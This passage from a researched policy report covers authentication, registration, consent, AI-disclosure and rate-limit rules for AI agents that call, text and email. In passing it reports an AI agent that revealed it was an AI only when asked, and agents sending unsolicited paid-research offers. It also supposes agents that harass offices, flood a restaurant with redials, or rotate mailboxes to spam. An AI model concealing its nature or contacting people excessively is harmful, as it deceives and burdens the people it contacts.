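For years, senders could ignore these standards with few consequences. In February 2024, Google began to require authentication from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and make the domain in the "From" line align with at least one of the domains authenticated by SPF or DKIM. A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. In November 2025, Google tightened enforcement, and it now delays or rejects mail that breaks the rules.

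Yahoo introduced similar requirements in 2024 but is less specific about who they apply to. Marcel Becker of Yahoo told the email company Mailgun that any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender.

Microsoft followed on May 5, 2025, with rules for domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, mail that doesn't comply goes to the junk folder first, and Microsoft may reject it if the sender doesn't fix the problem. According to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, senders whose mail is rejected receive a notice that their domain "does not meet the required authentication level".

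The rules had a large effect on email authentication, though no law required senders to make these changes. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that Google counted 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of that year.

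The effect on fraud is much less clear. A scammer who sets up the records for a new domain drops out of Google's count while sending just as much email. US losses to business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment, still came to $3.05 billion in the FBI's 2025 figures, as quoted by DMARC Report. Many of these frauds use lookalike domains or hacked accounts, which authentication doesn't catch.

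Many domain owners have also done only the minimum. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) scanned 12 million domains and found SPF records on 56.5% of them. Domain owners can satisfy Google's rules with a DMARC record that requests no action against forged mail. A 2026 study by EasyDMARC, which also sells DMARC services, found that only about 9% of domains had both a request to quarantine or reject such mail and reports on who was using the domain. If Hartley requests no action, a scammer who forges its exact address is more likely to reach the caterer.

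Most agents that work for one person or a small firm will never send 5,000 emails a day to Gmail, but the combined mail from a provider's shared domain may well reach that number, which puts the duty to authenticate on the provider. Google also exempts mail sent to Google Workspace, its service for organisations, so the bulk rules don't protect a caterer whose company address is hosted there.

Gmail requires even small senders to use an internet address that has a registered host name. Tenner, the agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier, failed this condition at one server but could have met it without telling anyone who its principal was.

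### Labels for email from agents

None of these standards shows whether a person or an agent wrote a message. In June 2026, Google employees Chuang and Gustafsson proposed a label that would. Their *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (2026) defines two new headers, which are lines of information attached to an email. The first, "Agent-of", identifies the message as sent by an agent and gives the email address of the person or people responsible for it. If an agent creates another agent, the new agent should carry the same information.

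The second header, "Agent-attribution", is for software only. It can describe more complicated arrangements, such as a company that runs an agent for a customer who has delegated part of the job to someone else.

A false label could send complaints to an innocent person, so under the proposal the sender should sign the headers with DKIM. A receiving server that uses the responsible person's address must confirm that the signature is valid and that its domain aligns with the address's domain. If Hartley's agent writes from hartley.example and lists the firm's manager at the same domain, the label passes this check.

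The check works less well for agents on shared domains. Suppose a student's agent has a mailbox at a channel provider, while the student uses Gmail. The provider's signature doesn't align with gmail.com, so the caterer's mail server must not rely on the student's address. The provider could solve this by giving each customer a contact address on its own domain and forwarding any complaints. The student then wouldn't have to reveal a private address to every business the agent writes to. However, the label's reliability would depend on how well the provider knows its customer.

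Chuang and Gustafsson call the label "simply a claim by the sender" and leave each receiver to judge its value. Fraudsters would leave it off, just as they would leave an AI mark off phone calls. A standard place to name a responsible person would still be useful for honest senders. A mail program could show a "contact this agent's owner" button, and a recipient could sort agent mail into one folder.

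The proposal is a first draft, marked experimental, and expires on December 21, 2026 unless someone renews it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the main email standards, lets anyone submit such drafts, so publication on its site doesn't mean approval. However, Google, whose employees wrote the draft, runs Gmail and could make the label matter by displaying it or rewarding senders who use it.

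Other ideas are at an even earlier stage or belong to one company. In *Structured Email and AI Agents*, a discussion on an IETF mailing list, Adam Sobieski gave an example of "From-Agent" and "To-Agent" headers, which could let Hartley's agent address the caterer's agent without emailing the caterer's own inbox. Drake's draft, which had an expiry date of August 23, 2026, describes a way to attach a hardware-backed proof to an email. It aims to make mass automated spam too expensive, however capable AI becomes. The proof would raise the cost of sending in bulk, but it wouldn't distinguish Hartley's agent from Hartley's manager.

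MultiMail, which sells mailboxes for agents, already adds a signed label to the email they send. Its *Machine-Readable AI Disclosure for Every Email Your Agent Sends* lists the label's contents, which include the agent's operator, whether MultiMail has verified that operator, and how closely a person supervises what the agent sends. The signature survives forwarding that would break DKIM. MultiMail says recipients can check it "without trusting the sender", but they do have to trust MultiMail, and they need software that recognizes the label. If every provider invents its own format, mail programs probably won't support any of them, which is a good argument for a common standard.

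### Registering to send texts in the United States

A company that texts Americans from an ordinary phone number has to say in advance who it is and what it will send. The registration system is called 10DLC, for "ten-digit long code", the industry's name for an ordinary US number. AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon and other carriers set it up, so registration is a condition for using their networks and not a federal law. Five- and six-digit short codes and toll-free numbers have separate systems.

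A business first registers a "brand" by giving its legal name, tax number, address and website, which a central registry compares with official records. It then registers a "campaign", which describes one use of texting. The business picks a category (such as login codes, delivery notices, customer care or marketing), supplies sample messages, and explains how recipients agreed to be texted. Reviewers can reject a campaign whose description is vague or doesn't match the company's website.

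A brand can also pay an outside company to vet it and score it from 0 to 100. The score affects how many texts the carriers will accept from the brand. Unregistered texts at first incurred extra fees and heavier filtering, but major messaging providers have blocked them since 2023.

10DLC therefore connects a sender to a declared purpose, which neither call signing nor email authentication does. This works well for many company agents. If a plumbing firm's agent texts customers about their appointments, the firm is the brand and customer care is the campaign, and it makes little difference that software chooses the words.

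A general-purpose assistant is much harder to fit into a registration category. It might text a landlord about a leak, a tutor about prices and a stranger about a second-hand bicycle they are selling. Businesses that send several kinds of message can use a "mixed" category, which has a low-volume version, but the sample texts in an application can't represent everything a user might later ask for. The applicant also has to explain how recipients agreed to be contacted, and the bicycle's seller agreed only by placing an advertisement.

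It is also unclear who the brand should be. The registry defines the brand as the business that the recipient believes is sending the message. For a personal assistant, that would be the user, but few private users have a business tax number. A lighter registration exists for sole proprietors, but a platform would need one for each user. If the platform registers as the brand for everybody, the carriers see only the platform, which is the same problem that resellers cause for KYC checks.

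Texts that people write to each other need no registration. If an assistant sends three texts a day from its user's own number, a carrier would have trouble telling them apart from texts the user wrote, and usually little reason to try. For platforms that supply numbers, carriers could create a campaign category for personal assistants. The platform would register once, promise to send only individual messages that a user has requested, and record which user requested each one. Reviewers would assess the platform's controls, because they would learn little from sample messages.

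### Registers of sender names in Singapore and Australia

In many countries, though not in the United States, a text can show a name such as "SingPost" instead of a number. Without controls, a scammer can use the same name, and the phone may put the fake message in the same thread as genuine ones. Singapore and Australia therefore register the names.

Singapore made registration compulsory for organisations on January 31, 2023. Texts from an unregistered name arrive under the label "Likely-SCAM", which *Anti Scam Measures*, by the country's telecoms regulator IMDA, compares to a spam folder. The trade site Commsrisk reported a plan to block unregistered names from the end of July 2023, but a later IMDA summary describes only the label. The number of registered organisations rose from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 in December 2023.

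SMS scam cases fell by 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory, according to IMDA. This is the best available evidence that a sender register reduces fraud, but other factors may explain part of the drop. Phone companies had started to scan texts for scams in 2022, and cases were already falling while registration was voluntary. Commsrisk cites a 64% drop in SMS scams between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022.

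Scammers had other ways to reach people. Scam cases of all kinds in Singapore reached a record 51,501 in 2024 before falling to 37,308 in 2025, according to Digital Journal.

Some scammers moved to apps that Singapore's register of text senders doesn't cover. *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes scams over iMessage and Google Messages, where messages sent under a fake name can appear alongside ordinary texts. More than 120 cases involved someone posing as SingPost, the postal service. In November 2025 the police gave Apple and Google six days to stop accounts from imitating government names and to make the profile names of unknown senders less prominent than their numbers.

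Singapore's clearest success has been using a single sender name for government texts. All government agencies have sent their texts as "gov.sg" since July 2024. They have sent 391 million, and no scam text has come from that name, according to MDDI, the digital development ministry. Scammers can still exploit the old names. Bernama's *Singapore Travellers To Malaysia Lose S$24,000 In Phishing Scams* (February 2026) reported at least ten cases in which people travelling to Malaysia received demands for unpaid tolls from "LTA", a name the transport authority had retired in 2024.

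Australia's SMS Sender ID Register started on July 1, 2026. Phone companies must label texts from unregistered names "Unverified", and recipients' phones group them in one thread. ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026) explains that the regulator chose to label these texts rather than block them while the register grows, so that appointment reminders and bank alerts still get through. Phone companies face penalties of up to A$250,000 for each breach of the rules.

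The label "Unverified" is milder than Singapore's "Likely-SCAM", which makes sense for a new register because it does less harm to genuine businesses that haven't registered. However, recipients may also take it less seriously. At the end of March 2026, 2,761 organisations had registered 3,648 names (ACMA, 2026). By June the total had passed 17,000 names (ACMA, *Some text messages to look different from 1 July*, 2026).

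Australia has no measured effects yet, and they will be hard to isolate because complaints to ACMA about scam texts had already dropped from 334 in the year to June 2024 to 87 the following year. Reported losses are a more useful baseline, since few victims complain to a regulator. Australians reported losing nearly A$18 million to SMS scams in the year before the launch.

Both registers protect well-known organisations from impersonation, which would help against an agent that poses as a bank in texts. They do little for a recipient who wants to know who is behind an unfamiliar agent. In Australia, phone companies can offer sender names only to organisations with a business number, and they must check that the customer has a legitimate reason to use the name, such as a matching trademark, according to ACMA (2025). A private person's assistant would not qualify, so it would text from an ordinary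 number, which neither country's register covers.

Agents can also avoid text registration by using other apps. AgentPhone and Inkbox offer iMessage, which neither 10DLC nor Singapore's register covers. Phone companies can't label or block individual iMessages because Apple encrypts and delivers them. Any label for agents on iMessage would have to come from Apple, as the changes in Singapore did.

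## Obtaining consent and telling people they are dealing with an AI

A signed call or an authenticated email shows, at best, who is behind it, but not whether the recipient agreed to be contacted or knows they are dealing with software. US law requires consent for many calls that use an artificial voice, but for almost no email. No general federal rule requires an agent to say that it is an AI.

### AI voices under the TCPA

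The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", but Congress did not define either kind of voice. On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls, the FCC decided in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that the restriction covers AI-generated voices.

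The FCC reasoned that an AI-generated voice is artificial because no person is speaking, and it refused to make an exception for software that claims to be as good as a live agent. In 2020 it had taken the same view of sales calls in which a human operator plays recorded clips to hold up one side of a conversation, requiring consent even though a person chose every clip. An agent that listens and answers therefore needs consent just as a recording does.

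AI robocalls are still legal but restricted, as Wiley Rein's alert *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains, although many headlines said the ruling had made them illegal. The caller generally needs the recipient's prior express consent. The call must begin with the name of the person or organisation responsible for it, and a sales call must also offer a way to opt out.

### Whether courts will follow the FCC

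Federal trial courts treated the FCC's reading of the TCPA as binding in suits against callers until the Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*. FCC orders are now only persuasive in private suits, according to the National Consumer Law Center. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025) lists the AI ruling among the orders that defendants can challenge as a result.

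The FCC's ruling would probably survive. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that companies still need consent, and the statute's wording supports this because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. In 2023, before the FCC ruled, a federal appeals court had already described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence", but that case was about text messages, so it did not decide the question for calls. A defendant could reply that Congress had one-way messages in mind, since the part of the statute on home phones covers voices used "to deliver a message", which describes a recording better than a conversation.

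Courts have been less willing to follow the FCC's stricter rule for sales calls, which requires written consent. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that spoken consent is enough, because the statute doesn't set a higher standard for sales calls. The decision applies in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). A federal court in Maryland agreed the next month, in a case where the plaintiff had allegedly given only spoken consent to prerecorded calls from a dental savings company (Sidley, *Maryland District Court Relies on Loper Bright*, 2026).

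Spoken consent would be very easy for agents to collect. A company's agent could end every customer service call by asking whether it may ring again with offers. If the customer later denies having agreed, the main evidence will be a recording or transcript that the company holds.

### Three calls and a text

Whether an agent needs consent depends mostly on the line it calls. The TCPA's consent rule covers mobile numbers, home phones, emergency lines, hospital patients' rooms and a few other lines, but not ordinary business landlines.

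Suppose an AI agent calls a stranger's mobile to sell solar panels. The stranger hasn't consented in any form, so the call is illegal regardless of the dispute over whether consent must be written. A human salesperson who dialled the same number by hand would not need prior consent, provided the number wasn't on the Do Not Call list.

An agent needs no consent to phone a restaurant's landline, whether to book a table or to sell the restaurant wine. The FCC's naming requirement is broader and covers "all artificial or prerecorded voice telephone messages". Under that wording, the agent should say at the start who is responsible for the call, and "I'm calling for a customer" doesn't seem to be enough.

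The legal position is different if the restaurant takes bookings on a mobile, because the statute protects mobile numbers whether people use them for work or at home. Many plumbers, cleaners and food trucks advertise only a mobile number. It is unclear whether advertising a number counts as consent to AI calls, so calling these businesses may be the biggest legal risk for consumer assistants. Platforms could at least check whether a number is a mobile before their agents call it.

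A call to a doctor's mobile to move an appointment needs consent, but the patient may already have it. The FCC has long treated giving someone a number as agreement to related calls. The Fifth Circuit took a similar view in the case of Radley Bradford, who put his mobile number on a pest-control agreement, scheduled renewal inspections four times after prerecorded reminders, and then sued, according to Olshan's *In the Fifth Circuit, Giving Your Phone Number Can Now Count as "Express Consent" Under the TCPA*. A doctor who gave a patient the number to arrange appointments has arguably agreed to this call. The argument is much weaker if the agent found the number in an online directory, so a platform has good reason to ask its user where a mobile number came from.

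The consent rule doesn't apply to most texts because they have no voice. A sender needs consent to text only when using an autodialer, which the Supreme Court in 2021 limited to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent that looks up one number and texts it isn't using such equipment. Courts also disagree on whether a text is a "call", as Kennedys' *Post-chevron chaos* describes. An agent may therefore be allowed to text a mobile number that it can't phone without consent, though carriers' registration rules restrict its texting more than the statute does.

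### Consent rules that changed in 2026, and one that may

On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers call mobile phones with recorded or AI voices without consent. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that the change would weaken a major deterrent to deceptive calls. The request includes call limits and opt-outs and was still pending on October 20 (The Dispute Index, *Political AI robocalls without consent*, 2026).

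An agent can help voters by answering questions in languages that no volunteer speaks. But it can also tell each voter something different, which makes lies harder to find.

Wiley Rein's alert *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) describes other changes that took effect on November 25, 2026. A caller may now treat an opt-out from one category of informational call, such as payment reminders, as covering only that category. An opt-out from a marketing call still ends all marketing calls from that caller. The FCC also made it easier for banks to send fraud alerts.

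The FCC's September draft, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), explained that someone tired of payment reminders might not want to lose fraud alerts too. That reasoning makes sense for a bank with a few message types, but an agent that can find a new reason to call each week could treat each reason as a new category.

Callers may now also choose a single way for people to withdraw consent, if they disclose it clearly. The choices are an automated voice or keypad option during the call, standard words such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or phone number. A caller that picks one can ignore requests made in any other way.

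The FCC made this change largely because businesses struggled to process requests in free-form language, which agents do well. A pharmacy's agent that can discuss a prescription can surely understand "don't call me again". Yet if the pharmacy has named a website as the only way to opt out, the agent may call again the next day. For calls by agents, the FCC should require callers to accept a spoken refusal.

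### What the FCC proposed in 2024

In August 2024, the FCC proposed rules specific to AI in a notice with nearly the same title as its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). When asking for consent, callers would have to tell people that it may include AI-generated calls. They would also have to disclose at the start of each call that the voice is AI-generated. For sales calls, the written agreement would have to authorise AI calls specifically.

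The FCC asked whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting ordinary recordings from the same company, and whether a tone or an icon should accompany the disclosure. It also asked how to treat existing consents, because banks and other large callers have collected millions of them without mentioning AI.

The proposed definition of an AI-generated call covers only outbound calls. A company whose AI answers the phone would have no new duty, because the TCPA applies only to the party that makes the call. If Gemini phones a restaurant and an AI concierge answers, the proposal would at most require Gemini to identify itself.

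The proposal apparently has not been adopted. In December 2025, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the agency would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). Depending on its wording, such a standard could replace state laws on AI disclosure with stricter, weaker or narrower rules.

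### State laws and the EU AI Act

Existing disclosure rules differ in what the caller must reveal and when.

| Rule | What the person must learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| FCC rule on artificial voices | Who is responsible for the call | At the start |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | That they are dealing with generative AI | When a consumer clearly asks; at the start of high-risk dealings with licensed professions |
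| Maine's chatbot law | That they are not dealing with a human | When a reasonable consumer might otherwise be misled |
| California's bot law | That an online account is a bot | When it would otherwise deceive people to sell something or win votes |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | That they are dealing with an AI system | By the first interaction, unless this is obvious |

The state laws fit consumer assistants poorly. Utah's and Maine's laws protect consumers from businesses that use AI, but when an AI books a restaurant table, it acts for the consumer, and the business is the one that doesn't know it is dealing with an AI. California's law covers bots online, so it does not clearly apply to phone calls. A separate California law, in force since 2025, requires a live announcer to warn people when a recorded message uses an AI voice. Because it was written for recordings, it may not cover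 an agent that composes its replies during the call.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act protects anyone who interacts directly with an AI system. It has applied since August 2, 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act but kept this date. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The exception for obvious cases doesn't cover an agent that sounds human. The AI agent that called Bouchon Racine in London said it was an AI only when asked, which would probably have broken the rule if the restaurant had been in Paris.

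Article 50 also requires AI-generated audio and text to carry a mark that software can read. Systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The requirement may achieve little for calls at first, because phone networks compress sound heavily, which can damage a mark hidden in the audio, and the restaurant's phone would need software to detect it.

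An agent could meet the FCC's requirement by naming its principal without mentioning AI, and it could meet Article 50 by saying it is an AI without naming anyone. A restaurant needs both facts to know whom to complain to and how to handle the conversation. The agent can give both in one sentence: "I'm an AI assistant calling for Maria Lopez."

### Email without consent

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets anyone send a commercial email without asking first. The sender must use accurate routing information and an honest subject line, identify an advertisement as such, and include a postal address and a working way to opt out. If a recipient opts out, the sender must stop within ten business days. These duties apply even to a single email. EU law generally requires consent before a company sends marketing email to a private person.

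Only the ban on false or misleading routing information is likely to matter for a request for quotes. The iLands agents' offers of paid research look more like advertising, so they probably needed an opt-out from the start, not just after Jeff Sebo complained.

An opt-out under CAN-SPAM normally applies to only one sender. If every agent on a platform has a different owner, a professor who opts out of forty offers may receive forty more from other agents the following week. iLands added a platform-wide unsubscribe option, which goes further than the law clearly requires.

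CAN-SPAM makes it a separate violation to use scripts to register multiple email accounts for sending unlawful commercial email. A spammer whose agent creates a new mailbox for each batch of offers would risk breaking this rule too.

### At the start, on request or by a signal

Telling people at the start of a call that they are talking to an AI lets them decide what to say with that in mind. This takes a few seconds, and the main drawback is that some people hang up.

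A duty to answer honestly when asked is less demanding, and it was enough for the co-owner of Bouchon Racine, who noticed something odd about the voice. But it protects only people who are suspicious, and fewer people will be as AI voices improve. A busy host is also unlikely to ask every caller whether they are human.

Of the three, only a machine-readable signal, such as an AI mark in the caller information or the proposed "Agent-of" header in email, lets a business sort calls and messages automatically. It doesn't inform people whose phone or mail program doesn't display it.

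Each of these methods can work where another fails. If a receptionist hears the introduction and passes the phone to a manager, the manager has missed it, so the agent should repeat it or at least answer honestly when asked if it is an AI. In email, a header disappears when someone copies the text into a new message, but a line in the signature usually survives. A sensible rule would require disclosure at the start and an honest answer at any point, and add the signal once phones and mail programs can show it.

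### What people do when they know

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu, 2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received real sales calls from either a voice chatbot or human staff. A chatbot that did not disclose it was a bot sold as much as proficient staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers thought the disclosed bot knew less and cared less, although it was just as competent.

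The drop may be smaller today, because people are far more used to AI and in the experiment it was smaller among customers with experience of AI. Voluntary disclosure is still hard to sustain, because a company that discloses could lose most of its sales to a competitor that doesn't. Honest companies therefore have a reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

Labels on written messages seem to have less effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. Most people believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the arguments were. A disclosure at the bottom of an email may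 therefore not protect people from manipulation. However, the participants were not being asked for money or a restaurant reservation, so the results may differ for calls and emails from agents.

### Scammers will not disclose

A criminal willing to impersonate a bank will not mind breaking a disclosure rule, so the case for disclosure has to rest mainly on the many honest callers. Google, Meta and OpenAI have reputations and assets to lose, and their users' requests could soon make up a large share of the AI calls that a restaurant or government office receives.

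The rule would also have some use against dishonest callers. An investigator with a recording can show that an agent failed to disclose, and doesn't need to prove that anyone meant to defraud. Platforms could also build the introduction into their software so that customers can't remove it, which would force a scammer to find another supplier. Telnyx already does something similar on trial accounts.

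People should draw no conclusion when a caller doesn't mention being an AI, just as they should draw none from a missing AI mark. In its 2024 notice, the FCC asked about phone software that could detect undisclosed AI voices. One example was a Google feature that runs on the phone and listens for language typical of scams. The agency worried that such tools have to analyse private conversations and that they might block legitimate AI calls, including calls made by disabled people.

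### People who speak with a synthetic voice

Under a literal reading of the FCC's ruling, someone who cannot speak and types words for a computer to say aloud is using an artificial voice, and so needs consent before calling a friend's mobile. To avoid this, the FCC proposed in the 2024 notice to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent and identification requirements, as long as the call contains no advertising. Callers would not have to prove a disability, because the agency thought requiring proof would be burdensome and intrusive.

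The exemption would be hard to apply to mobile numbers, because the TCPA allows the FCC to exempt only calls that cost the recipient nothing, and a caller can't know what phone plan a friend has. The FCC therefore also asked whether it could define "artificial voice" to exclude assistive technology. This seems better, because the person who types the words is the speaker and the computer supplies only the sound. For the same reason, that person shouldn't have to introduce themselves as an AI, which would be untrue and would encourage people to hang up.

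The FCC described its exemption as covering calls in which the disabled person is "present and communicating", so it would probably not cover an agent that phones a pharmacy alone on a disabled person's behalf. The pharmacist has the same interest as anyone else in knowing that the caller is software, but the disabled person may have no other practical way to call. The fairest arrangement is for the agent to disclose that it is an AI and for the pharmacy to be required to deal with it.

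Some tools fall in between, such as one that turns three typed words into a full sentence in the user's own cloned voice. A rule could count a call as the user's own if they are on the call and can approve or stop what the software says, however much it helped with the wording.

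## Limiting how much agents may call and write

An agent can have the recipient's consent, disclose that it is an AI and still call too often. Volume limits address this without requiring anyone to judge whether a call is honest or useful, but whoever sets them has to decide what to count and whose calls to add together.

### What to count, and for whom

| What the limit counts | What it catches | What it misses |
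|---|---|---|
| Attempts, including unanswered calls | Mass calling, constant redialling | One very long call |
| Minutes | An agent that keeps staff talking | Many calls of a few seconds |
| New recipients | Offers sent to hundreds of strangers | Repeated calls to one person |
| Simultaneous calls | A sudden burst from one account | Steady calling all day |
| Complaints | Contacts that people dislike | Fraud that the victim hasn't noticed |

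Each of these counts can apply to a phone number, an account, a principal, a platform or a recipient. A phone company can easily count calls from one number, but a principal may have several numbers. Telnyx limits each new account to ten simultaneous calls, and Muse limits each user to 20 calls a day. Only limits on a whole platform or on a recipient cover the combined calls of many unrelated people.

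### The token bucket

If a daily limit resets at midnight, an agent allowed 20 calls a day can make 20 just before midnight and 20 more just after. Software engineers often avoid this with a method called the token bucket. Each account has a store of tokens, and every call uses one. New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the store is full, and an agent that has run out must wait for a new one.

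Suppose the bucket holds five tokens and gains one every 30 minutes. An agent that made no calls overnight can phone five restaurants at nine in the morning, then one more every half-hour. By five in the afternoon it can make at most 21 calls, using the five tokens it started with and the 16 added during the day. In general, an agent can make at most *B* + *rt* calls in *t* hours, where *B* is the size of the bucket and *r* is the number of new tokens per hour. *B* therefore limits how many calls the agent can make at once, and *r* limits its average rate over time.

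Calls can also use different numbers of tokens. A call to a stranger might use three, and a reply to someone who has just phoned might use none. A separate bucket could limit call minutes.

Google Cloud gives a very strict version of this advice to developers who send email from its servers. It tells them to divide their daily quota by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day, and keep to that rate. A sender with a quota of 5,000 would send one email about every 17 seconds. Google Cloud warns that some emails in a short burst "might be silently dropped". Silently dropping emails would be a bad way to limit agents, because an agent that gets no answer may write again. An error message that says when to retry would work better.

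### Thresholds for email and texts

Gmail lets senders exceed its threshold of about 5,000 messages in 24 hours if they meet stricter conditions for bulk mail, including a limit on spam reports. Google tells senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which would be five and 15 reports per 5,000 emails. A rate above 0.1% makes a bulk sender's mail less likely to reach the inbox. A sender above 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days.

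A complaint rate puts pressure on platforms whose agents share a domain. If each of the 70,000 agents that iLands displayed in September had sent one email a day to a personal Gmail account, 70 spam reports would have brought the platform's complaint rate to 0.1%. A rate is much less useful for a small sender, because a single report can make it high. If an agent writes to 40 caterers and one reports it, its rate is 2.5%.

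Under the US 10DLC registration system, AT&T limits how many texts each campaign can send per minute, while T-Mobile limits how many each brand can send per day. A company therefore can't raise its T-Mobile limit by adding phone numbers. If a platform registers as the brand for all its users, they share one allowance, and a burst of texts from one user can delay everyone else's.

### India's limits on ordinary phone numbers

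Companies that make sales calls in India must register, but many call from ordinary ten-digit numbers instead. *Review of the Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference Regulations, 2018* (2024), a consultation paper by TRAI, the country's telecoms regulator, describes the penalties that then applied to them. After a first violation, the phone company sent a warning. After a second, it limited the number to 20 calls and 20 texts a day for six months. After a third, it disconnected all the caller's lines for up to two years.

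| Year | Six-month limits imposed | Disconnections | Complaints about unregistered callers | Complaints about registered callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 54,865 | 15,382 | 855,771 | 428,290 |
| 2022 | 77,213 | 32,032 | 904,359 | 178,690 |
| 2023 | 57,565 | 27,043 | 1,222,946 | 139,886 |

Complaints about unregistered callers rose by 43% in two years, while complaints about registered ones fell by two-thirds. TRAI says this happened because many businesses had started making promotional calls from ordinary numbers to get around the rules. The limit of 20 calls may still have helped, because complaints might have risen even faster without it. In 2023, phone companies also imposed the limit 256,220 times while they investigated complaints. But they imposed it for six months only after a second violation, and TRAI thought the lengthy process gave callers too much opportunity to keep calling.

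The regulator has since moved towards faster and broader penalties. In August 2024, TRAI (2024) ordered phone companies to disconnect all the lines of any unregistered sender that made spam calls. The paper it published later that month proposed replacing the 20-call limit with a bar on all outgoing calls. In 2025 TRAI lowered the threshold for action from ten complaints within seven days to five within ten days, according to Saraf and Partners' *Modifications to the 2018 Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference Regulations*.

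Since September 18, 2026, three complaints from different people have been enough to trigger an investigation if the phone company's AI system also flags the caller, according to Business Standard's *Trai tightens spam curbs, brings A2P calls under regulatory framework* (2026). Phone companies must also investigate when their systems flag five or more of a sender's numbers within ten days. They can recheck the sender's identity, verify it in person, bar outgoing calls and, for repeated violations, disconnect the lines.

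It is too early to judge these rules. *TRAI Cracks Down On Spam Calls*, in the Free Press Journal, reports that India recorded 1.53 million spam complaints from July to September 2026, more than in all of 2023. But most of that quarter came before the new rules, and complaining had become easier. AI systems flagged 19.9 billion suspected spam calls and messages in the same three months, about 13,000 for every complaint, so either very few people complain about spam or the systems flag many calls and messages that aren't spam.

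The September rules also cover calls that software starts without a person dialling, including calls in an artificial voice. A business must tell its phone company in advance that it makes such calls and which numbers it uses. Any other automated call counts as spam. Read literally, this would include a call that an assistant makes to a restaurant for a diner, although the rules are meant for commercial communication.

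### Calls that look like spam

US phone companies generally keep the thresholds in their call analytics secret so that spammers can't stay just below them. TRAI's 2024 consultation gives an idea of the patterns such software detects. According to Commsrisk, it proposed monitoring anyone who makes more than 50 calls a day for three signs of automated spam: a different recipient for each call, an average call length of under ten seconds, and far more outgoing than incoming calls.

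Software trained on robocalls could block a useful agent and miss a harmful one. A number that a platform uses to book tables for many diners could show all three signs, because it calls a different restaurant each time, many calls end as soon as the host says the restaurant is full, and hardly anyone calls back. An agent that harasses one office would show at most one of them, because it calls the same number repeatedly and keeps the staff talking, and it might never reach 50 calls.

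### One restaurant and 100,000 callers

In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. If 1% of them had Muse place one call a day, that would be more than 100,000 calls a day. Only paying subscribers can use the calling feature, so the true share may be smaller. No account would look abusive, since each would use a twentieth of its daily limit. Spread over all the businesses in the two countries, the calls would hardly be noticeable.

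Demand for restaurants isn't evenly spread, though. Barmann tried to book a San Francisco restaurant online when it released its tables and saw a month of reservations disappear in about 90 seconds, and suspected bots but had no proof. A restaurant that takes bookings by phone could face a similar rush.

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 calls, each from a different agent, go to the same restaurant within an hour. The restaurant has one phone line and each booking takes three minutes, so the host can handle only 20 calls. If the other 80 agents redial every five minutes, they redial 960 times an hour in total, and a person who phones is likely to hear an engaged tone. Each of these agents makes only 13 attempts, including its first call, which is within Muse's limit of 20 even if the limit counts failed calls.

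A stricter limit for each user would reduce redialling, but even one call per user per day, the lowest limit that leaves the feature usable, would allow all 100 agents to call.

Meta could do more because it can see that 100 users want the same restaurant. It could call once, ask which tables are free and offer them to its users in turn. It could also limit calls to the restaurant's number with a token bucket that gains ten tokens an hour. But if five platforms each did this, the restaurant could still get 50 calls an hour.

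Only a restaurant's phone company sees every call to the restaurant, and it usually can't tell which ones come from AI agents. If agents' calls were labeled as AI, the phone company could apply a single rate limit to all of them together and send calls over the limit to a recorded message or a booking page.

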